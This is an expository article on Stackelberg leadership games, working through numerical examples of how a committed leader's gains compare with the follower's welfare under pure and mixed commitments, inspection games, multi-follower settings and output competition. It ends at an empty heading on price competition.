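# Who gains when one side moves first: follower welfare and the division of surplus in games of partly shared interests

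## Leadership games and how a follower's gain is measured

A leadership game is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and then chooses her best reply. Economists also call it a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934) studied markets with two competing firms. In the standard version, one firm sets its output before its rival does and can earn much more than if both had decided at once.

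The benchmark in that comparison is the simultaneous game, which has the same players, choices and payoffs, but neither player sees the other's choice. Leaders tend to do well against this benchmark. Followers are harder to predict, since the same kind of commitment leaves some better off than simultaneous play would, some worse off, and some exactly where they were. Who gains, and how much, also matters for artificial intelligence, because an AI system might be unusually good at leading. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) links a model's frozen weights to the game theorist's "credible commitment", since others can believe a commitment to a policy that can no longer change. A system that committed first and left people to respond might keep most of the surplus its commitment created. Judging whether it would requires a definition of gain, and a small example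 shows how much the choice of definition matters.

### The quality game

A seller chooses between good and bad service, and a customer chooses whether to buy. Each cell below shows the seller's payoff on the left and the customer's on the right. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values the outcome.

| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
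| Bad service | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A purchase brings the seller 2 units, and good service costs the seller 1 unit whether or not the customer buys. The customer gets 1 unit if she doesn't buy. If she buys, she gets 2 from good service and 0 from bad.

A player's best reply is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other. In *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005) describes Nash equilibrium as the most central solution concept in noncooperative game theory.

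Suppose first that both choose at once. The seller's payoff is higher with bad service whether the customer buys (3 against 2) or not (1 against 0). The customer can work this out, and her best reply to bad service is not to buy. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore bad service and no purchase, which gives each player a payoff of 1. Both would prefer good service and a purchase, which would give them 2 each, but a seller who expected the customer to buy would provide bad service and get 3.

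Talk alone does not solve this problem. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, for a closely related game, that a player who merely states what she will do still has a reason to back out, and the other player, anticipating that, ignores the statement. For one player to lead, she must be unable to back out, and the follower must see the commitment before moving.

If the seller has that power, it might sign a contract with a ruinous penalty for poor service and show it to the customer. If it binds itself to bad service, she stays away and each gets 1. If it binds itself to good service, she buys, because buying gives her 2 and staying away gives her 1. The seller anticipates both replies and commits to good service, so each player gets 2, one unit more than before.

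The seller profits by giving up an option, which may look odd. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, on that observation. Schelling (1980) argues there that the power to commit oneself is equivalent to having the first move, and that it works through the other player's expectations, since the outcome still depends on a choice the leader does not control. Where no contract is available, an irreversible manoeuvre can also commit the leader. The Academy's paper gives the examples of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops and a firm that builds an expensive plant with low running costs so that its rivals will expect high output and produce less.

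### A finer promise

A contract for good service is a pure commitment because it fixes one action. The seller could also make a mixed commitment, which binds it to a set of probabilities over its actions. For example, it might commit to sending an experienced technician on a certain fraction of visits, chosen at random, so that the customer knows the odds when she orders but not who will come.

Let *p* be the probability of good service. If the customer buys, she expects 2*p*, and if she stays away she gets 1, so buying is a best reply whenever *p* is at least one half. The seller's problem then splits in two:

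- If *p* is below one half, the customer stays away and the seller gets 1 − *p*. The best it can do here is *p* = 0, for a payoff of 1.
- If *p* is one half or more, the customer buys and the seller gets 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*. The best it can do here is the smallest *p* that still brings her in, which is one half, for a payoff of 2.5.

So the seller promises good service exactly half the time. The customer expects 1 from buying, the same as from staying at home. The model has her buy when she is indifferent because the seller could make her prefer buying by promising slightly more good service, while giving up very little. At 51%, she expects 1.02 and the seller still gets 2.49.

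| | Seller | Customer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seller commits to good service | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Seller commits to good service half the time | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

Schelling's account of promises explains the last row. Unlike a successful threat, a successful promise has to be carried out, so anything promised beyond what was needed to persuade the other side is a loss to the person promising. If the favour is larger than necessary and cannot be divided, that person can promise a chance of it instead. Guaranteed good service is such a favour, because it gives the customer 2 when anything above 1 would have brought her in. Each percentage point by which the seller lowers the probability of good service raises its own payoff by 0.01 and lowers hers by 0.02, so the total falls as the seller's payoff rises.

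All of this depends on the customer seeing the odds but not the result of the coin toss. If the seller tossed the coin first and showed her the result, she would buy after heads, giving each side 2, and stay away after tails, giving each side 1, so both would average 1.5. Conitzer points out that, in general, randomising over which fixed action to commit to never beats committing to the best one, because the follower reacts to the action drawn. The seller gains the extra half unit because the customer is uncertain when she decides.

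In the quality game, pure commitment gives the seller 1 of the 1.5 units it could gain by committing. Mixing adds the last half unit but eliminates the customer's entire gain. Garrido-Merchán works through a similar matrix in which commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5, and remarks that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain. That is wrong for this matrix. If the leader commits to its second action, the follower chooses her second action too, and the leader earns 3, capturing two thirds of the gain.

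This result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that in two-player games in table form, apart from degenerate ones with certain ties, if the best commitment is a single fixed action, then that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. Good service with a purchase is not an equilibrium of the quality game, so committing to good service with certainty is never best for a self-interested seller that can mix. The customer gets a payoff of 2 only because the seller cannot commit to a mix (or because it cares about her, which the model so far rules out).

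### Four things "the follower gains" can mean

Did the customer gain from the seller's leadership? One can compare her payoff with at least four different numbers.

A player's gain from leadership is usually defined as her payoff in the leadership game minus her Nash payoff, and it can be negative. The customer is better off with a seller that can commit only if this gain is positive. Her gain is 1 when the seller commits to good service and 0 when it commits to the half-and-half mix.

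One can also compare the customer's payoff with the leader's, and the result may differ from that of the previous comparison. Under the pure commitment, the customer gets one unit more than in simultaneous play and the same payoff as the seller. Under the mixed commitment, she does no worse than at the Nash equilibrium but gets 1.5 less than the seller.

The follower's gain can also be measured against what she would get if she led, which the 2016 paper on bimatrix games calls her "commitment value". This comparison shows whether the leader's role is worth competing for. In the quality game, if the customer commits to buying with probability *q*, bad service is the seller's best reply for every *q*, so the customer gets 1 − *q*. Her best commitment is never to buy, which gives her 1. She does better when the seller leads with a pure commitment, so the leader's role is not worth competing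 for.

Finally, the follower's security level is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the other player does. It is the highest worst-case payoff among her strategies, mixed ones included. The customer's security level is 1, since staying away gives her 1 regardless of the service. A follower who replies optimally never gets less than her security level, because whatever the leader commits to, she can still play the strategy that guarantees it.

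In the quality game, the Nash payoff, the commitment value and the security level all happen to equal 1. This is slightly misleading, because a small change to the game makes them no longer all equal. Suppose the town funds good service by charging the customer one unit whenever service is good, whether or not she buys. The seller's payoffs stay the same. The customer's payoff becomes 1 if she buys good service, 0 if she declines it, 0 if she buys bad service and 1 if she declines it. Apart from the labels, this is the game that Conitzer uses to show the advantage of commitment.

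The levy does not affect the buyer's decisions, since she pays the same amount whether or not she buys. She still buys when good service is at least as likely as bad, and the seller still gets 1 in simultaneous play, 2 when it commits to good service, and 2.5 when it commits to an even mix of good and bad. The levy does change the buyer's own payoffs considerably. She gets 1 in simultaneous play, 1 when the seller commits to good service, and 0.5, half her Nash payoff, when it commits to the mix. Her security level has also dropped to 0.5, which she can guarantee by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy. As leader, she would get 1 by committing not to buy.

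| Customer's payoff minus... | Quality game, pure commitment (she gets 2) | Quality game, mixed commitment (she gets 1) | With the levy, mixed commitment (she gets 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| her Nash payoff | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| the leader's payoff | 0 | −1.5 | −2 |
| her payoff if she led | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| her security level | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The follower's welfare depends on the levels of her payoffs, but these payoffs affect the leader's best commitment only through the differences between them, which determine the follower's replies. Two games can therefore have the same optimal commitment and the same profit for the leader while the follower breaks even in one and loses in the other, so her welfare cannot be inferred from how well the leader does.

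The Nash comparison also has a weakness, which doesn't show up in the quality game because that game has only one equilibrium. The Academy's paper describes a game of Chicken in which two countries dispute a territory and each can mobilise or refrain. Suppose each gets 2 if both refrain and 0 if both mobilise, while a country that mobilises alone gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they move simultaneously, there are three equilibria: either country mobilises alone, or each mobilises with probability one half and expects 1.5. If one country can lead, it commits to mobilise and gets 3, and the follower gives way and gets 1. The follower's payoff is 2 lower than in the equilibrium where it mobilises alone, 0.5 lower than in the random one, and the same as in the equilibrium where it gives way. In games like this, a "gain from leadership" means little unless we specify which equilibrium would otherwise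 have occurred.

The Academy's paper also considers a country that commits to mobilise if and only if the other does, and finds that both then refrain. This commitment is a threat, a rule for reacting to the other side, and leadership games exclude such rules. The leader fixes its own strategy, the follower replies, and play ends.

Economists sometimes use two of these measures at once, and then it matters to keep them separate. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) proves that in symmetric games between two firms, under some regularity conditions, the follower either does better than the leader or does worse than in the simultaneous game. In those games, a follower who earns less than the leader has therefore also lost from the leader's commitment. This inference does not hold in general, since the customer facing the mixed commitment earns 1.5 less than the seller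 but no less than she would have earned without any commitment.

### The leader's share

The leader's share of what commitment creates is the leader's gain divided by the sum of both players' gains. When the seller commits to good service, each player gains 1, so the share is 50%. When it commits to the half-and-half mix, the seller gains 1.5 and the customer gains nothing, so the share is 100%.

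The ratio makes sense only when neither gain is negative and their sum is positive. With the levy, the seller's mixed commitment raises its own payoff by 1.5 and lowers the customer's by 0.5, which gives the seller a "share" of 150%. This figure doesn't describe a division of joint gains, because part of the seller's gain comes from the customer's loss. In a two-player game where the leader can mix, only the follower's gain can be negative, because the leader's payoff is at least as high as its Nash payoff, as von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

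Even where the leader's share is well defined, it needs a common unit. Multiplying a player's payoffs by any positive number changes no best reply. If the customer's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the seller behaves exactly as before, but under the pure commitment the customer's gain is now 10 against the seller's 1, and the leader's share drops from 50% to about 9%. The totals of 4 and 3.5 also make sense only if both players' payoffs are in the same unit, such as money. Rescaling does not change the sign of either player's gain, so the customer still gains something from the pure commitment and nothing from the mixed one, and the leader's share under the mixed commitment stays at 100%.

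The share also doesn't measure how much the follower gains. Her share is 50% whether she gets one unit of a two-unit gain or half of a tiny gain, which is almost nothing.

### Where there is something to divide

Dividing a gain is an issue only when there is one and the players disagree about it. Schelling called such games mixed-motive, because the players are both partners and competitors. He plotted each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie along a falling line, so whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. In a game of pure common interest, they lie along a rising line. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of points joined by a rising line and at least one pair joined by a falling line. The quality game is mixed-motive because moving from good service without a purchase to good service with one raises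 both payoffs, while moving from there to bad service with a purchase raises the seller's payoff and lowers the customer's.

Conitzer's example is Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, each deciding whether to get off at the next station without knowing what the other will do. Suppose Holmes wins a prize if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it if they get off at the same one, so the game is pure conflict. If Holmes visibly committed to a station, Moriarty would get off there too, so the best Holmes can commit to is a coin toss, which is what he would have done anyway. Conitzer notes that in every two-player game of pure conflict, the best mixed commitment is the same as the equilibrium strategy. Neither player gains from leadership, so the leader's share of the gain is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

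Next, suppose that both men win the same prize if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. Commitment is now very useful, because if one man visibly gets off first, the other can follow him. But they gain equally, so they have nothing to compete over. In the last version, they again win only if they meet, but Holmes's prize is larger at one station and Moriarty's at the other. Whoever commits first will choose the station where his own prize is larger, and the other will follow him there for the smaller prize, because otherwise he would get nothing.

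## Committing to a random mix: what the leader gains and the follower may lose

In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), von Stengel and Zamir proved that in every two-player game with finitely many actions, a leader who can mix does at least as well as in simultaneous play. In 2010 they studied the wider class of games with convex strategy sets, in which any weighted average of two available strategies is also available. The probability mixes over a fixed list of actions form a convex set, and so does a range of prices.

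The theorem compares sets of payoffs because both versions of a game can have several equilibria. Leonardos and Melolidakis, in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, set out what it implies for finite games. The leader's equilibrium payoffs in the leadership game form an interval. Its lower end is at least as high as the leader's lowest Nash payoff. Its upper end is at least as high as the leader's highest Nash payoff and anything the leader could get in a correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and both are willing to follow it. For almost all payoff numbers, the interval is a single point, so the leader gets at least as much as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium.

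No matching theorem protects the follower, as the customer who pays the levy has already shown.

### An inspector with a roulette wheel

An inspector decides whether to check a firm, and the firm decides whether to comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector's payoff is on the left.

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |
| Do not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |

If both choose at once, no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. An inspector who expects compliance does not inspect, but a firm that expects no inspection cheats. In the only equilibrium, both sides mix. The inspector inspects with probability 0.1, which makes the firm indifferent, because cheating then brings it 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as complying. The firm cheats with probability 0.2, which gives the inspector a payoff of −2 whether or not it inspects.

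Now suppose the inspector announces the 10% probability and binds itself to it, for instance by deciding each day with a roulette wheel that the firm can examine. The firm is still indifferent, but now it complies. The inspector pays only for the occasional visit and gets −0.1 instead of −2. The firm gets 0, as before, so the leader gets all of the gain.

Von Stengel, in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), proves that this pattern holds for every two-by-two game with the same cycle of preferences, provided that the inspector prefers compliance to cheating at the equilibrium inspection rate. The committed inspector uses the same probability as in simultaneous play, and the follower's payoff doesn't change. He credits the original observation to Michael Maschler and extends it to inspections spread over time. Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods and the firm intends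 one violation. A successful violation gives the firm 1 and the inspector −1, while a caught one gives the firm −1 and the inspector −1/2. By his formulas, the inspector gets −2/3 without commitment and −1/3 with it, and the firm gets 1/3 either way. With commitment, the firm obeys the rule while an inspection remains and violates it once the inspector has none left.

### Why the leader cannot lose

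The inspection game also shows why the theorem is true. A leader can always commit to the mix it would play in a Nash equilibrium. The follower is then willing to use any action she mixes over in that equilibrium, because she would not mix over them unless they were equally good for her. Against the 10% inspection rate, compliance gives the inspector −0.1 and cheating gives it −9.6. The inspector's Nash payoff of −2 is the average of these, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. At least one of the numbers in an average is as high as the average, so if the follower picks the reply the leader likes best, the leader gets at least its Nash payoff. Another commitment may give it more.

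If the follower has only one best reply to the leader's Nash strategy, committing to that strategy reproduces the Nash outcome exactly, so the leader's best commitment can't leave it worse off than in that equilibrium.

Both versions require that the leader can commit to its Nash strategy. Conitzer notes that committing to a single fixed action can be a bad idea, as when you show an opponent that you will play Rock in Rock-Paper-Scissors. If the inspector could commit only to a single action, it could always inspect and get −1, but it would lose ten times as much as with the roulette wheel.

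A game of Chicken between two countries can illustrate correlated equilibrium. Each country gets 2 if both refrain and 0 if both mobilise. If only one mobilises, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both refrain, only the first mobilises, or only the second does. It then tells each country only its own part. A country told to refrain knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to refrain or to mobilise. Refraining and mobilising would both give it 1.5 on average, so it has no reason to disobey. A country told to mobilise knows that the other will refrain, so it obeys because mobilising gives it 3 instead of 2. Each country's expected payoff is 2.

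Suppose the first country could commit instead. When the mediator would tell the second country to refrain, the first mobilises half the time and averages 2.5. In the remaining case it gets 1. The first country can avoid the bad case by committing to mobilise with probability one half. The second is still willing to refrain, so the first averages 2.5. (Committing to mobilise for certain is better still, as before.) The same step works for any correlated equilibrium. The leader splits it up by what the follower hears, then commits to its own mix from the case where its average payoff is highest. In Conitzer's formulation, the leader solves the same problem as finding its best correlated equilibrium, but without the conditions that keep the leader itself obedient, and removing conditions can't lower the best achievable payoff.

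### The follower who doesn't care

The proof relies on an indifferent follower choosing the reply that the leader prefers. The leader can usually ensure this by giving up very little, as the seller could by promising 51% good service instead of 50%. If the firm cheated at an inspection rate of exactly 10%, the inspector could improve on any rate above 10% by choosing a slightly lower one that was still above 10%. The inspector would then have no best commitment, and the game would have no equilibrium. In equilibrium, therefore, the firm complies at 10%.

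This argument works when the leader can induce the reply, meaning that some nearby commitment makes it the follower's only best reply. Sometimes none does. Leonardos and Melolidakis give this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is Up and Right, which gives each player 2. If the leader commits to Down, the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3 if she chooses Left. The leader cannot make her strictly prefer Left, because even a small probability of Up makes Right strictly better for her. The leader's payoff can therefore be anything from 2 to 3, depending on how the follower breaks the tie. If she is known to choose Left when indifferent, the leader will play Down and her payoff will fall from 2 to 0, whereas a follower known to choose Right keeps her 2.

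Such games are rare in the sense that a small random change to the payoffs removes the problem. But Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that a different fragility is common. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply that would leave the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique, and it is either a single action and stable, or a mix of two or more actions and unstable. The inspector's 10% is of the second type, because at that inspection rate a firm loses nothing by cheating, and its cheating costs the inspector 9.5.

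They also show that when the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the best commitment is a mix with a possible loss of at most Δ shrinks at least in proportion to Δ/*W* as *W* grows. This doesn't mean the loss is usually large, since the best commitment may well be a single action. Real games also aren't drawn at random. In games of pure conflict, for instance, every optimal commitment is stable, since two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader.

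A cautious leader will therefore leave a margin, but whether the follower benefits depends on the game. Suppose the leader believes that the follower would give up as much as 0.1 of its own payoff to hurt the leader. The seller in the quality game must then promise good service at least 55% of the time, which lowers its payoff from 2.5 to 2.45 and raises the customer's from 1 to 1.1. The inspector must raise its inspection rate from 10% to 10.1%, at which cheating would give the firm an expected payoff of −0.1. But a firm that complies gets 0 at any inspection rate, so it gains nothing from the inspector's caution.

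### A follower who can end up anywhere

A follower can be indifferent between two replies whether her payoff is high or low. Leonardos and Melolidakis report that von Stengel and Zamir made this point in 2004 with a three-by-three game containing a parameter, in which the follower can end up above or below her Nash payoff. The following game has the same property. In it, *d* is subtracted from the follower's payoff whenever the leader plays Top, whichever reply she chooses.

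| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 4 − *d* | 0, 2 − *d* | 0, −*d* |
| Middle | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose first that both players choose at once. Middle gives the leader 1 more than Top in every column, so the leader never plays Top. Without Top, Centre is better than Left for the follower in both remaining rows. Without Left, Bottom is better than Middle for the leader. The follower then prefers Right. The only Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives each player 2 and does not depend on *d*.

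One can find the best commitment by taking each of the follower's replies in turn, finding the mix that gives the leader the highest payoff while keeping that reply optimal for her, and comparing the results. Conitzer describes this method and shows that a computer can carry it out quickly even for large games, whereas nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium. If the follower plays Centre or Right, the leader never gets more than 2. If she plays Left, the leader's best row is Middle, which gives 3, but she will choose Left over Centre only if Top is at least as likely as Middle. Any weight on Bottom makes Left less attractive to her and earns the leader nothing against it. So the leader commits to Top and Middle with probability one half each, she plays Left, and the leader gets 2.5.

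Like the levy, the charge does not change the follower's replies, but it does affect her payoff, which is ½(4 − *d*) + ½(2) = 3 − *d*/2.

| *d* | Leader's gain | Follower's payoff | Follower's gain | Leader's share | Follower's security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | +1 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | undefined | 0.33 |

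The leader makes the same commitment, gets the same reply and earns the same profit in all four rows.

Her security level, in the last column, is the only lower bound on her payoff that holds in general, and it is a poor guide to what she will get. When *d* is 1, for example, she can guarantee herself 1 by tossing a coin between Left and Right. In this game she gets well above her security level for every *d* in the table, whereas the customer with the levy gets exactly her security level.

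### When each side has two actions

When each side has only two actions, we can say exactly when the follower loses. This depends first on whether the leader's best commitment differs from its strategy in a Nash equilibrium. If they are the same, the follower gets the same payoff as in that equilibrium, because it is replying to the same strategy. This is true of the inspector's commitment and of the commitments in many security games, where a defender spreads guards over targets and an attacker picks one. Conitzer cites a proof that every optimal commitment by the defender is also a Nash strategy if guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it. The attacker then gets what it would have got in some Nash equilibrium, although the defender may gain.

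Leonardos and Melolidakis show that in two-by-two games without degenerate ties, the leader can have an optimal commitment outside Nash play only if two conditions hold. First, one of its actions must be strictly dominated, meaning that the other action is better for it whatever the follower does. Second, some mix must make the follower indifferent and, with one of her replies, give the leader at least its Nash payoff. In the quality game, both conditions hold for the seller, whose dominated action is good service. They cannot hold for both players at once, so at most one player can gain in this way by surprising an opponent who expects Nash play.

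Given these conditions, they prove that the follower can end up below her Nash payoff if and only if her security level is below her Nash payoff. There is a more direct way to see what is going on. At the leader's commitment the follower is indifferent, so we can calculate her payoff as though she kept the reply she uses in the Nash equilibrium. The only thing that has changed for her is that the leader now plays its dominated action with some probability *q*. Her gain is therefore

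*q* × (her payoff from her Nash reply against the dominated action − her Nash payoff).

The follower loses exactly when the leader's dominated action would hurt her if she kept her own action unchanged. This test is equivalent to their condition, and it also distinguishes followers who gain from those who neither gain nor lose.

One of their own examples is a good test. It is the quality game with different labels and two changes to the payoffs. The seller gets 1 less whenever the customer stays away, and the customer gets 1 less whenever service is bad, whether or not she buys, as if the levy had moved from good service to bad.

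| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Bad service | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In simultaneous play the seller provides bad service, the customer stays away, and each gets 0. The best commitment is again good service half the time. The customer then buys, the seller gets 2.5 and the customer gets 0.5. Her security level is 0 because she can stay away. This equals her Nash payoff, so the theorem implies that she doesn't lose.

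| | *q* | Nash reply against good service | Nash payoff | Follower's gain | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality game | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Levy on good service | ½ | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Charge for bad service | ½ | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

Good service helps a customer who stays at home in the last game, hurts her in the levy game, and doesn't affect her in the original. This effect determines how well she does as a follower, even though she ends up buying in all three games.

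Leonardos and Melolidakis leave open the corresponding conditions for larger games, and they show that the two-by-two results don't carry over unchanged. In the game below, neither of the leader's actions is dominated, and the only Nash equilibrium is Up and Right, where each player gets 0.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 1, 3 | 4, −2 | −1, 2 |

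The leader nevertheless does best by committing to Down two thirds of the time, which is not a Nash strategy. The follower replies with Left, and the payoffs rise to 5/3 for the leader and 4/3 for her. The exception is fairly mild, because Down is dominated once we delete Centre. The follower never plays Centre, since Right is always better for her.

Half of the reasoning holds in games of any size. A follower can always keep her old reply, so she never gets less than that reply would earn against the leader's commitment. If the commitment doesn't lower what her old reply earns, she cannot lose. In the last game, keeping Right would earn her 4/3, which is what she gets. The converse fails in larger games because she may have a better reply to switch to. In the three-by-three game, keeping Right would earn her −*d*/2, far below her Nash payoff of 2, yet she gains from the leader's commitment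 whenever *d* is less than 2.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

Commitment can also help both players greatly. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, each player receives that amount. If they differ, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus 2, and the other player receives the lower claim minus 2.

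Each player wants to claim one less than the other. The best reply to a claim of 100 is 99, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down to 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2 and receive 2, although they would have received 100 each if both had claimed 100.

A leader who can commit only to a single number should claim 100. The follower then claims 99 and receives 101, while the leader receives 97. Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that the leader does slightly better by committing to claim 100, 99 or 97 with probability one third each. Claims of 97, 98 and 99 are then equally good for the follower. If the follower chooses 99, which the leader prefers, each player receives 98⅓ on average.

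| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Leader commits to 100 | 97 | 101 | 198 |
| Leader commits to the best mix | 98⅓ | 98⅓ | 196⅔ |

As in the quality game, mixing raises the leader's payoff, lowers the follower's and shrinks the total. Here, though, the follower loses only 2⅔ of a gain of 99, while the customer in the quality game lost all of its gain. The leader's share under the mix is 50%. Most of the gain comes from both claims being high, and the leader cannot be paid for a high claim unless the follower is too, so the two compete only over the bonus.

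Leonardos and Melolidakis find the leadership solution more convincing than the Nash equilibrium, partly because people in experiments make claims much closer to it. The experiments are evidence against the Nash prediction, but they hardly show that leadership explains the behaviour, since players in the standard game move simultaneously and neither can commit. The game does show that security levels can be almost useless for predicting payoffs. Each player's security level is 2, which is also the Nash payoff, but the follower receives nearly fifty times as much in the leadership solution.

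It also shows how extra options can hurt a player who can't commit. If one player could claim only 100, the other would claim 99 and the first would get 97. If the first player could also make any claim from 2 to 99, it would get only 2. A leader's best payoff, by contrast, never falls when it gets more actions, because it can commit not to use them.

### Several followers

As von Stengel and Zamir found, the leader's guarantee stops at two players, and a small team game shows what goes wrong.

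An owner keeps a safe in either the north or the south store. Two thieves each choose a store, and it takes both of them to carry the safe. If both choose the store with the safe, the owner loses 5 and each thief gains 5. Otherwise nobody gains or loses anything.

When all three choose at once, there are three equilibria. In the first, the safe is in the south and both thieves go north. The owner loses nothing, and neither thief can do better by going south alone. The second is the same with north and south swapped. In the third, each player chooses north or south with equal probability, so both thieves find the safe a quarter of the time and the owner's expected payoff is −1.25.

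Suppose the owner commits to a probability for each store and the thieves see these probabilities. Both thieves go to the store with the higher probability, so the owner does best by making the stores equally likely. The thieves then pick one together and succeed half the time. The owner's expected payoff is −2.5, which is worse than in any of the three equilibria, and the thieves do better than in any of them.

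The proof for two players breaks down at the step where the leader repeats its Nash strategy. The owner does repeat it, by tossing a coin as it would in the third equilibrium. But in simultaneous play the thieves could not both settle on the north store, because an owner who expected them there would move the safe south. A committed owner cannot move it, so the thieves can coordinate. A single follower has nobody to coordinate with, and she can exploit the leader's commitment only by choosing a best reply, which she was already doing in simultaneous play.

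This result assumes that the thieves choose the store best for both of them. If they kept tossing separate coins after seeing the commitment, the owner would still get −1.25. A leader facing several followers therefore has to predict how they will choose among the equilibria its commitment leaves them, and the payoffs alone don't determine that choice.

A leader may also influence the choice by sending each follower a private recommendation, as the mediator did in the game of Chicken. With one follower, this does not help the leader. Conitzer reports a proof that the leader then always has an optimal plan that sends the follower the same message every time, which amounts to an ordinary mixed commitment. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) notes that with two or more followers, recommendations can make the leader strictly better off.

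For example, suppose the mediator gets 1 if neither country mobilises and 0 otherwise, and can only talk to them. Left alone, the countries play one of their three equilibria. The best of these for the mediator is the one in which each country mobilises with probability one half, so peace holds a quarter of the time. With the private recommendations described above, peace holds a third of the time, and each country's expected payoff rises from 1.5 to 2.

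Recommendations can also work against the followers. Suppose the owner always puts the safe in the south store and tells each thief to go north. A thief who expects the other to obey gains nothing by going south alone, so obeying is an equilibrium and the owner loses nothing. But if the thieves can talk to each other, they will go south together and take the safe.

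## Prices, quantities and other graded choices: when following beats leading

When a single follower chooses from a continuous range, a leader often does not need to randomize. A firm that sets a price or an output can shift its rival's response gradually by changing that number. Whether this helps or hurts the rival depends mostly on the direction in which the rival adjusts.

Two players' choices are strategic complements when one player choosing more makes the other want to choose more, and strategic substitutes when it makes the other want to choose less. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1985 paper by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer. More precisely, the choices are strategic complements for a player if her gain from choosing slightly more rises with the other player's choice, and strategic substitutes if it falls.

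Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, call actions plain complements when an increase in one player's action raises the other's payoff, and plain substitutes when it lowers that payoff.

### Two firms choosing output

Two firms sell the same good and have no costs. The market price is 12 minus their total output, so a firm that produces *q* while its rival produces *r* earns *q*(12 − *q* − *r*). Its best output is 6 − *r*/2, which falls by half a unit for each extra unit the rival produces, so outputs are strategic substitutes. If both firms choose at once, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

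Now suppose one firm can commit to an output first.

| Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |

The leader does best at 6, where it gains 2 and the follower loses 7 because it sells less at a lower price. The leader's share is undefined here, as it was for the customer who paid the levy.

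The leader's committed output is not a best reply to the follower's output of 3. If the leader could revise its output after the follower had settled on 3, it would cut back to 4.5, which would raise the price to 4.5 and its profit to 20.25. In a game in table form, a fixed commitment outside the equilibrium is almost never best, but it can be with graded choices because even a slight change by the leader changes the follower's reply. The leader would not gain by randomizing, because the follower's best reply depends only on the leader's average output, and a random output earns the leader less than producing that average for certain.

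The two firms' combined profit falls from 32 to 27, but buyers gain. Total output rises from 8 to 9 and the price falls from 4 to 3, so consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 32 to 40.5. This gain of 8.5 is larger than the follower's loss, and the combined surplus of the leader, the follower and the buyers rises from 64 to 67.5.

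That benefit to buyers depends on the setting. *Stackelberg and Cournot competition under equilibrium limit pricing* (Haan and Maks, 1996) confirms that leadership lowers prices in a simple market with two sellers. It also shows that leadership need not lower prices when an established firm is trying to keep a rival out and would lead if the rival entered, and it derives conditions under which leadership lowers expected welfare. The follower doesn't always lose either. A leader with private information about demand may produce less to suggest that demand is weak, and *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) finds many cases in which the follower then does better than the leader.

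### Two firms choosing prices

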